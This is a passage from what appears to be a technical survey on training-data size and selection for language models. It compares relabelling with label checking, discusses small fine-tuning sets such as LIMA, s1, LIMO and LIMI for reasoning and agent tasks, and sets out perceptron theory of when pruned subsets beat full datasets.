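Most teams have one group of annotators and a fixed budget, so they have to decide whether to label new examples or check old ones, not whether to get 450 expert labels or 100,000 crowd labels. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared labelling with checking, using a total of 12,000 labels. Their datasets had labels from several people for each example, so they could simulate collecting a label by drawing one at random.

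One option was to label 12,000 examples once. Another was to label 4,000 examples three times and take the majority vote. A third was to label 10,000 examples once, fine-tune a model on them, and use the remaining 2,000 labels to get two more for each of the 1,000 examples with the highest loss. The scores below are averages over up to three models, from simple word vectors to a 750-million-parameter version of DeBERTa.

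| Task | 12,000 labelled once | 4,000 labelled three times | 10,000 labelled once, 1,000 of them rechecked | 12,000 with the best available labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| MultiNLI | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions about news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Labelling everything three times was the worst choice for every model on every task. Rechecking the suspicious examples beat labelling new ones by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Those gains are no larger than the typical variation between seeds, which was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on the news questions. There was also little to gain, since using the best available labels for all 12,000 examples, which would have exceeded the budget, added only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

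The formula for random mistakes predicts much the same ranking. If annotators are wrong with probability e, a majority vote of three is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. Assume that e is 10% and that n examples with an error rate of e are worth n(1 − 2e)² correctly labelled ones. Chen and colleagues found that about 57% of the high-loss sentiment examples really had a wrong label, which gives the following estimates:

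| Use of 12,000 labels | Examples | Wrong labels left | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 12,000 | 10% | 7,680 |
| Three labels each | 4,000 | 2.8% | 3,560 |
| One label each, 1,000 random examples rechecked | 10,000 | 9.3% | 6,630 |
| One label each, 1,000 suspicious examples rechecked | 10,000 | 5.4% | 7,950 |

Rechecking is worthwhile only if the model is good at finding mistakes. When Chen and colleagues rechecked random examples, DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, scored lower on all four tasks than it did with 12,000 single labels, as the table would suggest. Ranking examples by low confidence, as in *Dataset Cartography*, worked less well than ranking them by loss, because only 19% of the sentiment examples it picked out were mislabelled. The estimate in the table's last row is rough because the mistakes that remain after rechecking are no longer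 random.

Under the same assumptions, voting never catches up, however careless the annotators. The 4,000 voted examples are worth

(1 + 2e − 2e²)² ÷ 3

times as much as the 12,000 single ones, which stays below 0.75 for every e under one half. This assumes that unlabelled examples cost nothing. If the examples themselves are scarce, as policy violations are, a team may run out of new ones and have nothing better to do with its budget than check the labels it has. Voting also does nothing about a mistake that all the annotators share.

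Rechecking crowd labels has to cover a reasonable share of the dataset to matter. Chen and colleagues rechecked a tenth of their examples and found that, on sentiment, a quarter would have worked better. Google's experts rated about 650 ads for the easier task, so correcting that many crowd labels would have changed less than 1% of the 100,000. A separate expert-labelled set was probably a better use of the experts' time. Google could also have fine-tuned on the crowd labels first and then on the expert labels, but Krause and Chang compare the two sets only as alternatives.

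## One thousand worked solutions against a million in training reasoning models

Google's ad classifier learns from yes-or-no labels, while a chatbot or a model that solves mathematics problems learns from written answers. During fine-tuning, such a model predicts each token of the example answer from the question and the tokens before it, and the loss is the average over the whole answer. An SNLI label gives a model one thing to predict, while an answer of 500 tokens gives it 500. The number of examples is therefore a less reliable measure of the amount of training data for these models than for classifiers.

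### A thousand answers for a chatbot

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone, and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 automatically generated examples.

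Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with people. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The comparison with Alpaca is weak evidence for it, because the two training sets differ in quality as well as size. In a better-controlled test on a smaller LLaMA, filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples without adding variety improved ratings very little. But helpfulness ratings partly reflect tone and layout, which fine-tuning should teach if the hypothesis is right.

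*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises the replies. Comparisons of token probabilities before and after chat training showed that much of the difference was in a small set of stylistic tokens, as the hypothesis predicts. Other work found that the remaining gaps were in reasoning, and the paper's own experiments suggest that reasoning is less superficial than format.

Researchers still disagree about what makes an example good. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) ranked the examples in two instruction sets by four simple measures, then fine-tuned two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on the low, middle and high third of each ranking. The ratio of answer length to prompt length best predicted which examples were useful. This result follows partly, and almost automatically, from the setup. The thirds contained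 equal numbers of tokens, and a model learns mainly from answer tokens, so the third with the highest ratio gave the models more to learn from. The experiments also used only one seed.

Training on LIMA's Stack Exchange data gave better results than training on its wikiHow data, even though the wikiHow answers are about 150 times as long as their prompts and the Stack Exchange answers only four or five times as long. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the Stack Exchange questions.

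### How s1 and LIMO chose their solutions

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, trying an approach, checking it and often starting again. In early 2025, two groups each used 1,000 or fewer worked solutions to teach this to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had already fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, so "no examples" in the comparisons below means no examples beyond that fine-tuning.

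Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, narrowed 59,029 questions down to 1,000:

1. They collected the questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics competitions, and had Google's Gemini write the reasoning and answer for each.
2. They removed failed and badly formatted items, which left 51,581, and set aside 384 from sources they considered excellent.
3. They removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, which left 24,496.
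4. They picked a subject at random, then a question within it, favouring those with long solutions. They repeated this until they had 1,000 questions from 50 subjects.

The 1,000 solutions did not have to be correct, and an automatic check accepted only 53.6% of them. If 46.4% of a binary classifier's training labels were randomly wrong, it would need almost 200 times as many examples as it would with correct labels. But a solution can contain many sound steps and still end in a wrong answer, so the model could learn how to work through a problem from solutions that failed.

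In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems. They removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, kept those on which even the strongest reasoning models often failed, and balanced the subjects, leaving 817 problems. For each problem, they gathered solutions from people and several models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They discarded solutions with wrong answers and chose the ones that explained the difficult steps most fully and included the most frequent checks of the work.

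Two of their experiments support this care. Both trained on 500 problems and tested on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school competition. Models trained on the solutions they rated highest scored about 15 points more than models trained on the ones they rated lowest for the same problems. Training on problems from past AIME papers gave scores about 16 points higher than training on easy problems, though some of that gain may come from familiarity with the competition.

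Both groups explain their results much as Zhou and colleagues did, arguing that pretraining exposed the model to a great deal of mathematical reasoning and that a few examples are enough to bring it out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from s1. The best evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who also fine-tuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5, on the 817 solutions. It reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5, whose pretraining had included more and better mathematics.

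The small number of examples also leaves out the training of the models that wrote them. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts at a problem and reinforces the successful ones. Muennighoff and colleagues put the number of samples in the millions. s1 also required Gemini to write all 59,000 solutions before the selection began.

### Four scores from different experiments

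The best models now solve nearly all AIME problems, so scores from early 2025 are of interest only for comparing training sets. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, put four of them in one table, as a puzzle for their mathematical theory of data selection to explain:

| Further training examples | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 56.7% |
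| 59,000 | 53.3% |
| 114,000 | 50.2% |

The first and last figures come from Ye and colleagues, and the middle two from Muennighoff and colleagues, who tested in a different way. The apparent fall in accuracy beyond 1,000 worked solutions may therefore partly reflect the difference in testing. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% for the same model with no further training.

The middle two figures are not comparable with each other either, because the 56.7% was scored with extra help at test time. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, the software added the word "Wait", which made it continue and sometimes correct itself. Without this, the model trained on 1,000 solutions scored 50.0%, one problem fewer than the model trained on 59,000. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the large one.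 A model trained on a random 1,000 scored 36.7%, four problems fewer than the one trained on the chosen 1,000. The experiment therefore supports selecting examples, and the claim that 1,000 good ones can roughly match the pool they came from while using 7 hours of GPU time instead of 394, but it does not show that the other 58,000 did any harm.

The 50.2% is the weakest figure in the series. Ye and colleagues obtained it by fine-tuning Qwen on OpenThoughts-114k, a public set of solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The OpenThoughts team had trained its own model, OpenThinker-32B, on the same set and reported 66.0%.

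*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) retested all these models under the same conditions, with eight attempts at each problem. The table shows these results beside the figures that others had reported.

| Training set | Examples | Reported accuracy | Measured again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 or 26.7 | 14.6 |
| s1, solutions by Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0, or 56.7 with "Wait" | 35.8 |
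| s1.1, solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 64.7 | 56.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 53.8 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 66.0 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek's own 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 64.2 |
| OpenThinker2 | about 1 million | – | 71.7 |

Measured this way, models trained on the larger sets score higher on the whole test, though those trained on 800,000 examples do no better than those trained on 114,000. The order in the earlier series therefore came largely from differences in testing and training. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn about such comparisons in general in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, because a reasoning model's score also depends on the prompt, the sampling method and the rule for when it stops.

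Which model wrote the solutions matters more than most of the differences in dataset size. For s1.1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's solutions with DeepSeek-R1's, and accuracy in the repeated test rose by 20.5 points with no increase in the number of examples. Two other open models from early 2025, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, were each trained on 17,000 examples. Sky-T1 used solutions from an early version of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ and scored 43.3%, while Bespoke-32B used solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and scored 63.3%.

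Careful selection made little difference when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 1,000 of them, drawn evenly from seven branches of mathematics, and the model scored 55.7%, about the same as s1.1 and LIMO. They had removed solutions with wrong answers and then taken the longest, though they describe the set as random. Muennighoff and colleagues had used length as one of their signs of difficulty, so this set was partly selected in the same way as s1's.

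### Where the additional solutions help

Sun and colleagues divided the 30 problems into four levels and varied the number of examples. The first six rows below come from their experiments, and the last two are for the OpenThinker models.

| Examples | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
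| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
| 114,000 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| about 1 million | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 71.7 |

The first 1,000 examples raised accuracy on the whole test by 41.1 points, and the medium problems account for 26.5 of those. Going from 1,000 to a million added another 16.0 points, of which 14.5 came from the hard problems. On this test, then, 1,000 examples bring over 70% of the gain from a million. Someone who looks at average scores can reasonably call 1,000 nearly enough, and someone who needs the hard problems solved cannot. (Dohmatob and colleagues give the last hard score as 64.9.)

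The contrast between medium and hard problems comes partly from how Sun and colleagues defined the categories. They sorted the problems after seeing the results, and counted a problem as medium if models trained on small sets solved it more than half the time. They found the same pattern on the 2025 competition, but sorted those problems in the same way.

Medium problems seem to require mainly the habit of working at length and checking the work. Models trained on 1,000 solutions from any single branch of mathematics scored between 51% and 59% on the whole test, and they approached medium problems in much the same way whichever branch they had trained on. Training on short solutions or on Gemini's solutions was not enough.

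Hard problems have more steps, and an error in any of them spoils the answer. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of a correct answer is

p = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

where each s is the chance of getting one step right. Sun and colleagues split one geometry problem into four steps and posed them separately. LIMO's model got them right in 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of attempts, which multiplies to 19%, and it solved the whole problem in 12.5% of attempts. If every hard problem had four equally difficult steps, the rise from 28.4% to 64.6% would mean a rise from 73% to 90% per step.

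LIMO's model solved 88% of the 30 problems at least once in eight attempts, against 90% for DeepSeek-R1, although the LIMO model's average accuracy was 25 points lower. This fits the view that the model largely had the ability before this training. Additional solutions may therefore mostly make the model more reliable, which a user who gets only one answer also needs.

The effect of dataset size itself remains uncertain. One hard problem is worth 8.3 points, and the gap between 10,000 and 114,000 examples is four correct attempts out of 96. The OpenThinker models' training data also included science, programming and puzzles, and their developers chose their own training settings. The clearest trend is in the runs from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, but those made five passes over the data, so a larger set also meant longer training. With 100 examples, the model trained for only about 16 steps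 and performed worse than before training. Mosbach and colleagues had found that training BERT for longer fixes many failures on small datasets, and some of the gain from 100 to 1,000 examples may also come from longer training.

Adding more solutions improved accuracy on the hard problems more than choosing solutions to suit them. When Sun and colleagues picked the 1,000 questions most similar to the hard test problems, accuracy on those problems rose from 28.4% to 33.6%. Doubling the original set, which had not been chosen with the test in mind, raised it to 38.5% (their text implies about 35%).

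No amount of fine-tuning helped with the four hardest problems. STILL-3, a model that could run Python programs, solved them in 25% of attempts, and DeepSeek-R1 solved them in 9%.

### Seventy-eight examples for agents

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made a stronger claim for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line. The team fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 examples. Each is the full record of a programming or research task that a doctoral student and OpenAI's GPT-5 worked on together until they succeeded. The examples average 42,400 tokens, so the 78 contain about 3.3 million tokens in total, more than four times as many as LIMA's 1,000 examples.

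| Training set | Examples | AgencyBench | Average of seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 | 45.6 |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2 | 43.5 |
| AFM, web tasks | 7,610 | 36.7 | 32.4 |
| AFM, programming tasks | 10,000 | 47.8 | 38.0 |

The gain over the 10,000 examples is 25.7 percentage points. The paper's text gives it as 53.7 points, but 53.7% is the relative improvement (25.7 ÷ 47.8). The gain is still large, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of examples, because every set comes from a different source. The set of 260 is also small, and training on it gave a worse result on AgencyBench than no training at all.

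LIMI's examples match the test unusually well. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, in programming and research. Xiao and colleagues collected their examples for the same two fields, in the same command-line tool that the models used in the test. The query they use to illustrate their approach asks for a version of the board game Gomoku, built in stages up to an advanced computer opponent, and one of the ten AgencyBench tasks is almost identical. If that query was among the 78 training examples, the test was not independent of the training.

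On the seven other tests, the gain over the untrained model falls from 28.4 points to 3.4, and to 1.3 (50.0 against 48.7) when the models work without the command-line tool. LIMI is good evidence that a few long, well-matched examples can teach a model to work in a particular setting. To show that 78 examples are better than 10,000, the researchers would need a larger set from the same source. They could have built one, since their method had produced several thousand more queries.

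### Solutions a model already finds likely

The right examples may also depend on the model being trained. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only the solutions. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, answered about 12,000 mathematics questions. For each question, the researchers picked the answer to which the model being trained already gave either the highest or the lowest probability. The table shows average results over ten tests, first for the likely answers and then for the unlikely ones.

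| Learning model | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 21.8 / 13.3 | 23.4 / 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 29.7 / 18.7 | 32.1 / 25.5 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 44.1 / 35.0 | 47.8 / 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 45.9 / 38.3 | 47.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 68.6 / 64.7 | 69.6 / 71.1 |

After one pass, training on likely answers worked better for every model. After five, it still worked better for the three smaller models, but unlikely answers were slightly better for the two larger ones, scoring higher on six of the ten tests with the 7B model and nine with the 8B model. Dang and colleagues suggest that a small model cannot reproduce reasoning far from its own and falls into repetition, while a larger model slowly learns something new from such reasoning. In one of their examples, the 1.5B model trained on unlikely answers copied the question and then wrote "2023" over and over.

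Unlikely answers hurt small models by a large and consistent margin. They help larger models by only 1.0 to 1.5 points, and the noise may be that large. Each score is the best of up to 20 saved versions of the model, picked on the test itself. The best score over five passes should never be lower than the best over one, but on one test the 8B model's was two points lower. The models also differ in more than size, since the 7B model specialises in mathematics and the 8B model belongs to a newer generation.

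The result helps explain why LIMO's difficult problems worked on a 32B model, and is a reason not to copy the recipe for a small one. It also affects tests of set size, because a single pass over the data can make difficult solutions seem less useful for training than they are.

### What developers of open models do

Developers continued to use far more than 1,000 examples after s1 and LIMO appeared. The OpenThoughts project used 114,000 examples for its first 32B model and about a million for its second, and DeepSeek used 800,000 for the smaller models it trained on R1's solutions. Training on a stronger model's solutions remains standard practice. Dang and colleagues cite DASD-4B-Thinking, a 2026 model trained on answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and say the pools of such answers can be very large.

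Cost is one likely reason. Another model writes the solutions, so a larger set requires more computing time instead of human work. At the rate Muennighoff and colleagues report for their 59,000 examples, training on a million would take about 6,700 GPU hours, or about $13,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Generating the solutions costs extra. A developer whose model will serve many people can easily justify that expense for a gain of 16 points, but a team testing an idea may prefer s1's 7 GPU hours.

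Open models also no longer learn to reason through fine-tuning alone. According to Hariri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss rely on reinforcement learning, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning has one version trained on selected solutions and another with reinforcement learning added. In tests by Sun and colleagues, QwQ-32B, which also used reinforcement learning, solved 70.8% of the hard problems, more than any model fine-tuned on solutions alone. A smaller set of worked solutions might be enough if reinforcement learning follows, because the solutions may only need to give the model a good start.

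A model that learns only from worked solutions still seems to benefit from large sets of them, mainly on problems with many steps, but the gains shrink quickly. On the hard problems, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples added 24 points, and going from 10,000 to 1 million added about 12. A developer with 1,000 solutions from a weak model would probably gain more by having a stronger model rewrite them than by collecting ten times as many from the weak one.

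## A mathematical account of when a subset beats the full set

Test error usually falls as a training set grows, but each new example helps less than the one before it. In many experiments the error follows a power law:

error = c × P^(−ν)

Here P is the number of training examples, and c and ν are constants for a given kind of model and task. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher and colleagues quote exponents (ν) between 0.35 and 0.48 for machine translation and 0.095 for a large language model. Ten times as much data cuts the error by 60% with an exponent of 0.4, but by only 20% with 0.095. Fine-tuning follows such laws less regularly. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) points out that the loss after fine-tuning depends on a model's design as well as its size, so a law fitted to one pretrained model may not hold for another.

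Sorscher and colleagues took this slow progress as a sign that many examples are redundant, and worked out how much choosing examples better could help. Dohmatob and colleagues later extended the theory to data with wrong labels.

### A student that learns from a teacher

The theory replaces the neural network with a perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers. Each input is a list of N random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The perceptron multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The weights form an arrow in N-dimensional space, and the boundary between "yes" and "no" runs through the centre at right angles to the arrow. A teacher perceptron with fixed weights labels all the examples, and a student perceptron is trained on them to recover the teacher's boundary.

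An example's margin is its distance from the teacher's boundary. The smaller the margin, the harder the example. That boundary isn't known in advance, so the selector is a briefly trained perceptron that estimates the margins.

Which examples to keep depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions. Suppose the boundary between two classes is a line on a sheet of paper. Points far from the line show roughly which way it runs, but many slightly tilted lines would separate them equally well. Points close to the line rule out most of those tilts. It is therefore better to keep the close points when there is plenty of data to establish the rough direction, and the far points when there is little.

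When examples are chosen at random, the student's error is proportional to N/P, a power law with an exponent of 1. Keeping a fixed share of the hardest examples lowers the error at first, but the exponent eventually returns to 1. Beating the power law requires shrinking the share as the dataset grows, and the error can then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept.

Drastic pruning requires a very good selector. If the selector's arrow is 10 degrees off the teacher's, it gets only 5.6% of examples wrong, yet keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

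### A labeller that may be wrong

Dohmatob and colleagues separate the labeller from the truth. Their model works as follows:

1. Every input consists of d random numbers from a bell curve (d plays the role of N).
2. A labeller assigns each label according to its own boundary, which may differ from the true one.
3. A selector with a third boundary keeps either the examples close to that boundary or those far from it. In a second version, it also rejects every example whose label it disagrees with.
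4. A linear classifier learns from the examples that remain, by minimising the squared difference between its output and the label.
5. The test compares its answers with the true labels.

The labeller's quality, ρ, is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the true one. Two boundaries at an angle θ disagree in two opposite wedges, which together take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π. The labeller's error rate is therefore

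error = arccos(ρ) ÷ π

For a cosine of ρ = 0.9, the angle is 0.451 radians, or about 26 degrees, and the error is 0.451 ÷ 3.142, or 14%. Reducing the error to 5% requires a cosine of 0.988.

Like the keyword rules for Hausa headlines, this labeller makes systematic mistakes. A classifier trained on unlimited data from it therefore learns the labeller's boundary and also gets 14% wrong.

Dohmatob and colleagues derive an exact formula for the test error as the numbers of examples and dimensions both grow without limit at a fixed ratio. The formula also works at moderate sizes. In simulations with 200 dimensions, its predictions were off by an average of 1.8% of the test error.

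### Keep hard or keep easy

Their Theorem 2 compares ways of keeping the same share of the data when there are far more examples than dimensions. When the selector is nearly perfect, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the labeller is also nearly perfect, and the easiest if the labeller is poor.

To see why a poor labeller changes the answer, draw the true boundary as a vertical line and the labeller's as a second line through the same centre, tilted by 26 degrees. All the wrong labels lie in the two wedges between the lines. Close to the vertical line, a point needs to be only a little way up or down to fall inside a wedge. Far from it, the wedge begins so high up or low down that few points reach it. For unlimited data and a perfect selector, the formulas give these results:

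| Training data | Wrong labels | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 14% | 14% |
| Hardest half | 27% | 13% |
| Easiest half | 2% | 4% |

With a perfect labeller there are no wedges, so the reason for keeping easy examples no longer applies. But the theorem cannot show that hard examples beat the full set, because the full set gives zero error when labels are perfect and data is unlimited. Hard examples can only do better by reducing the error faster as the data grows.

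Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, calculates that speed, noting that the earlier papers had not formally proved which strategy is optimal. With perfect labels, a perfect selector and many more examples than dimensions, the results are approximately

full set: error = 0.24 × √(N ÷ P)

hardest 2N examples: error = 0.27 × N ÷ P

The very best choice is a thin band of 2N examples close to the boundary that leaves out the closest ones, which lowers the factor from 0.27 to 0.23. For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the theory gives:

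| Training data | Test error |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2.4% |
| Random 200 | 21% |
| Hardest 200 | 0.27% |
| Best band of 200 | 0.23% |

Two of the assumptions limit how useful this result is. The first is a perfect selector, which already contains the true boundary, so an engineer who had one could use it as the classifier without training a model. The second is the squared loss, which is part of why the full set does badly here. The perceptron in *Beyond neural scaling laws* reaches an error proportional to N/P on unpruned random examples. Dohmatob links the slower rate to losses that, like the squared loss, lack an exponential tail. The logarithmic loss used to fine-tune BERT and RoBERTa has an exponential tail, so hard examples may improve them less.

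When data is scarce, the gain from keeping easy examples is small. For 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, the best choice under Dohmatob's formula is to keep the easiest 54%, which lowers the error from 47.5% to 47.1%. In simulations with a selector 36 degrees off the correct direction, the full set was best.

A subset can still beat the full set when the selector is more realistic. In an example from *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026), the inputs form two clusters, and a classifier trained on the full set selects examples from that same set. A second classifier, trained with the logarithmic loss on only the examples far from the first one's boundary, can outperform a model trained on everything. The far examples clearly indicate where the cluster centres lie.

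### Four simulated cases and ImageNet

Dohmatob and colleagues simulated small and large datasets with perfect and flawed labels, and varied the share of examples they kept. In each case, they compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random selection. The table shows what gave the lowest error.

| Examples | Perfect labels | Flawed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Full set | Full set |
| 5,000 | Small hard subset | Full set |

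In the simulations, discarding data helped only when data was abundant and the labels were good. But the simulations did not include keeping easy examples, which, by Theorem 2, is the strategy to use when labels are flawed, and which cuts the error from 14% to 4% in the example above. The results in the right-hand column therefore show that keeping hard or random examples did not help when labels were flawed, but they do not settle whether another subset would beat the full set.

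The selector's stated settings also contain an error. They give it a cosine of 1 with the truth and 0.5 with the labeller, but a perfect labeller has the same arrow as the truth, so the two cosines should be equal. Dohmatob's later simulations use consistent settings and confirm that a small subset of hard examples can beat the full set when the labels are perfect.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on real data by having a vision transformer, an image model with a design similar to BERT's, label ImageNet photographs and select from them. When the model had trained on 160,000 images, keeping easy examples worked better. When it had trained on 1.2 million, keeping hard examples worked better and came close to the result with the true labels. The switch fits the theory, but a model trained on more images both labels and selects better, so the experiment does not separate the effect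 of the amount of data from the effect of label quality.

In another experiment, the model trained on its own labels over several rounds. Accuracy fell when the model used all the images and held steady when it used only hard ones with valid labels. Theorem 2 implies that easy examples are better when the labeller is flawed, so checking the labels may have mattered more than choosing hard images.

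Dohmatob and colleagues also apply the theory to the AIME scores of models trained on 1,000 or more worked solutions. They treat the Qwen model, before this training, as a good labeller for most problems and a poor one for the hardest. But Qwen did not write the solutions it learned from, so the theory's measure of label quality should describe the models that wrote them.

### What counts as abundant for a pretrained model

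The theory defines how abundant data is by the ratio of examples to dimensions. If every parameter counts as a dimension, fine-tuning data is always scarce. The larger RoBERTa model, for example, has about 900 parameters for every training pair in MultiNLI. The best choice under the theory would then be to keep the easy examples or the full set.

But Aghajanyan and colleagues found that RoBERTa can reach most of its full fine-tuning performance on some tasks with only a few hundred trainable parameters. If those parameters are the relevant dimensions, MRPC has 18 examples per dimension and QQP has about 470. Both datasets then look abundant, and hard examples should be worth keeping. This would also explain why pruning might work well with pretrained models, since a model with less to learn needs fewer labels before its data is abundant.

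That step is an unproven interpretation. A few hundred numbers may not be enough for the last few points of accuracy, which matter most in comparisons with the full set. The inputs in the theory are also pure noise apart from the label, whereas a pretrained model already gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

The best evidence for this account comes from image classification. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on the CIFAR-10 images with the highest EL2N scores. With 10% of the images (5,000), the model matched or beat the result from the full set. Paul and colleagues had needed half of the images to match the full set when they trained networks from scratch.

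Language experiments don't support cutting that far. The rule of keeping twice as many examples as dimensions, applied literally to QQP, would leave about 1,550 of 363,000 pairs. RoBERTa failed to learn from a much larger subset, the 6,900 most ambiguous WinoGrande problems.

### Two meanings of "hard"

The theory conflicts with the language experiments partly because researchers define difficulty differently. In the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, a hard example lies close to the selector's boundary, where a classifier would give each label a probability of about one half. Such examples resemble the ambiguous ones of Swayamdipta and colleagues. The highest EL2N scores instead go to examples where the model confidently predicts a different label from the one given, such as the mislabelled MultiNLI pair with "fortunate" and "unfortunate". In the theory, such a pair lies far from the boundary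 and counts as an easy example with a wrong label.

The second version of the selector would discard that pair because of its label. The theory is therefore consistent with the finding that BERT does better without the highest-scored few per cent. It also fits the good results from the ambiguous third of SNLI.

The theory also fits Du and colleagues' poor results from selecting data with the small ELECTRA model, but it doesn't explain why scores from BERT-large worked better on Adversarial NLI than scores from the more accurate DeBERTaV3-large.

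### Why scored subsets can lose to random ones

Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, are much less favourable to difficulty scores. They show that keeping only the examples above or below some score excludes whole regions of the data, however large the dataset. For a large enough neural network and a score that depends on the labels, they prove that keeping a small enough share of the examples leaves an error that more data cannot remove. A random subset does not have this problem, so it must do better once there is enough data. The proof does not establish how small the share has to be, but they cite experiments in which most scoring methods do worse than random selection when 30% or less of the data is kept.

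The two theories differ mainly in what they assume about the classifier. When both the true labeling rule and the classifier are linear, examples in a thin band near the boundary determine the right answer everywhere else. A flexible network can fit that band perfectly and still give any answer in regions where it has no examples. BERT and RoBERTa are flexible networks, although pretraining probably limits how erratic their predictions are on unfamiliar text.

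Ayed and Hayou also show that selecting examples with a score that uses the labels can reverse a task. They generated data with partly random labels, so that even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong, and kept the examples with the largest errors. When only 20% of the data was left, the regions of the two labels had swapped, so a classifier trained on this subset learns to predict the opposite label. In a 20-dimensional version, the problem persisted even with a million examples. The same mechanism probably explains OPT-350M's reversed answers on SST-2.

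Ayed and Hayou address this by choosing some of the training examples at random. Suppose an engineer can train on only 2,000 of 10,000 examples. The engineer picks 1,800 by score and draws the other 200 at random from the remaining 8,200. Each random example then counts 41 times in the loss, because it stands for 41 examples. This removes the distortion on average, but a few heavily weighted examples make the result noisier. Ayed and Hayou do not claim that the method always beats random selection.

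### Results outside the theory

Both theories assume that the classifier reaches the lowest possible loss on whatever examples it receives. They do not model the steps of training, including the early ones where easy examples could help, so they cannot explain why RoBERTa failed on small ambiguous subsets of WinoGrande or why adding easy problems helped.

The theory also has a gap on out-of-distribution accuracy, where ambiguous examples helped RoBERTa most. Theorem 2 covers a simple case in which the input features are independent of each other and the test inputs follow the same bell curve as the training inputs, so no feature can act as a shortcut that works in training and fails in the test. The general formula allows the test inputs to have a different spread, but the rules about hard and easy examples do not cover that case.

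Dohmatob and colleagues leave experiments on text to future work. A direct test would fine-tune RoBERTa on datasets of several sizes, add systematic labelling mistakes at several rates, and compare easy, hard and random subsets for each combination of dataset size and error rate. Unlike the ImageNet experiment, it would vary the amount of data and label quality separately.
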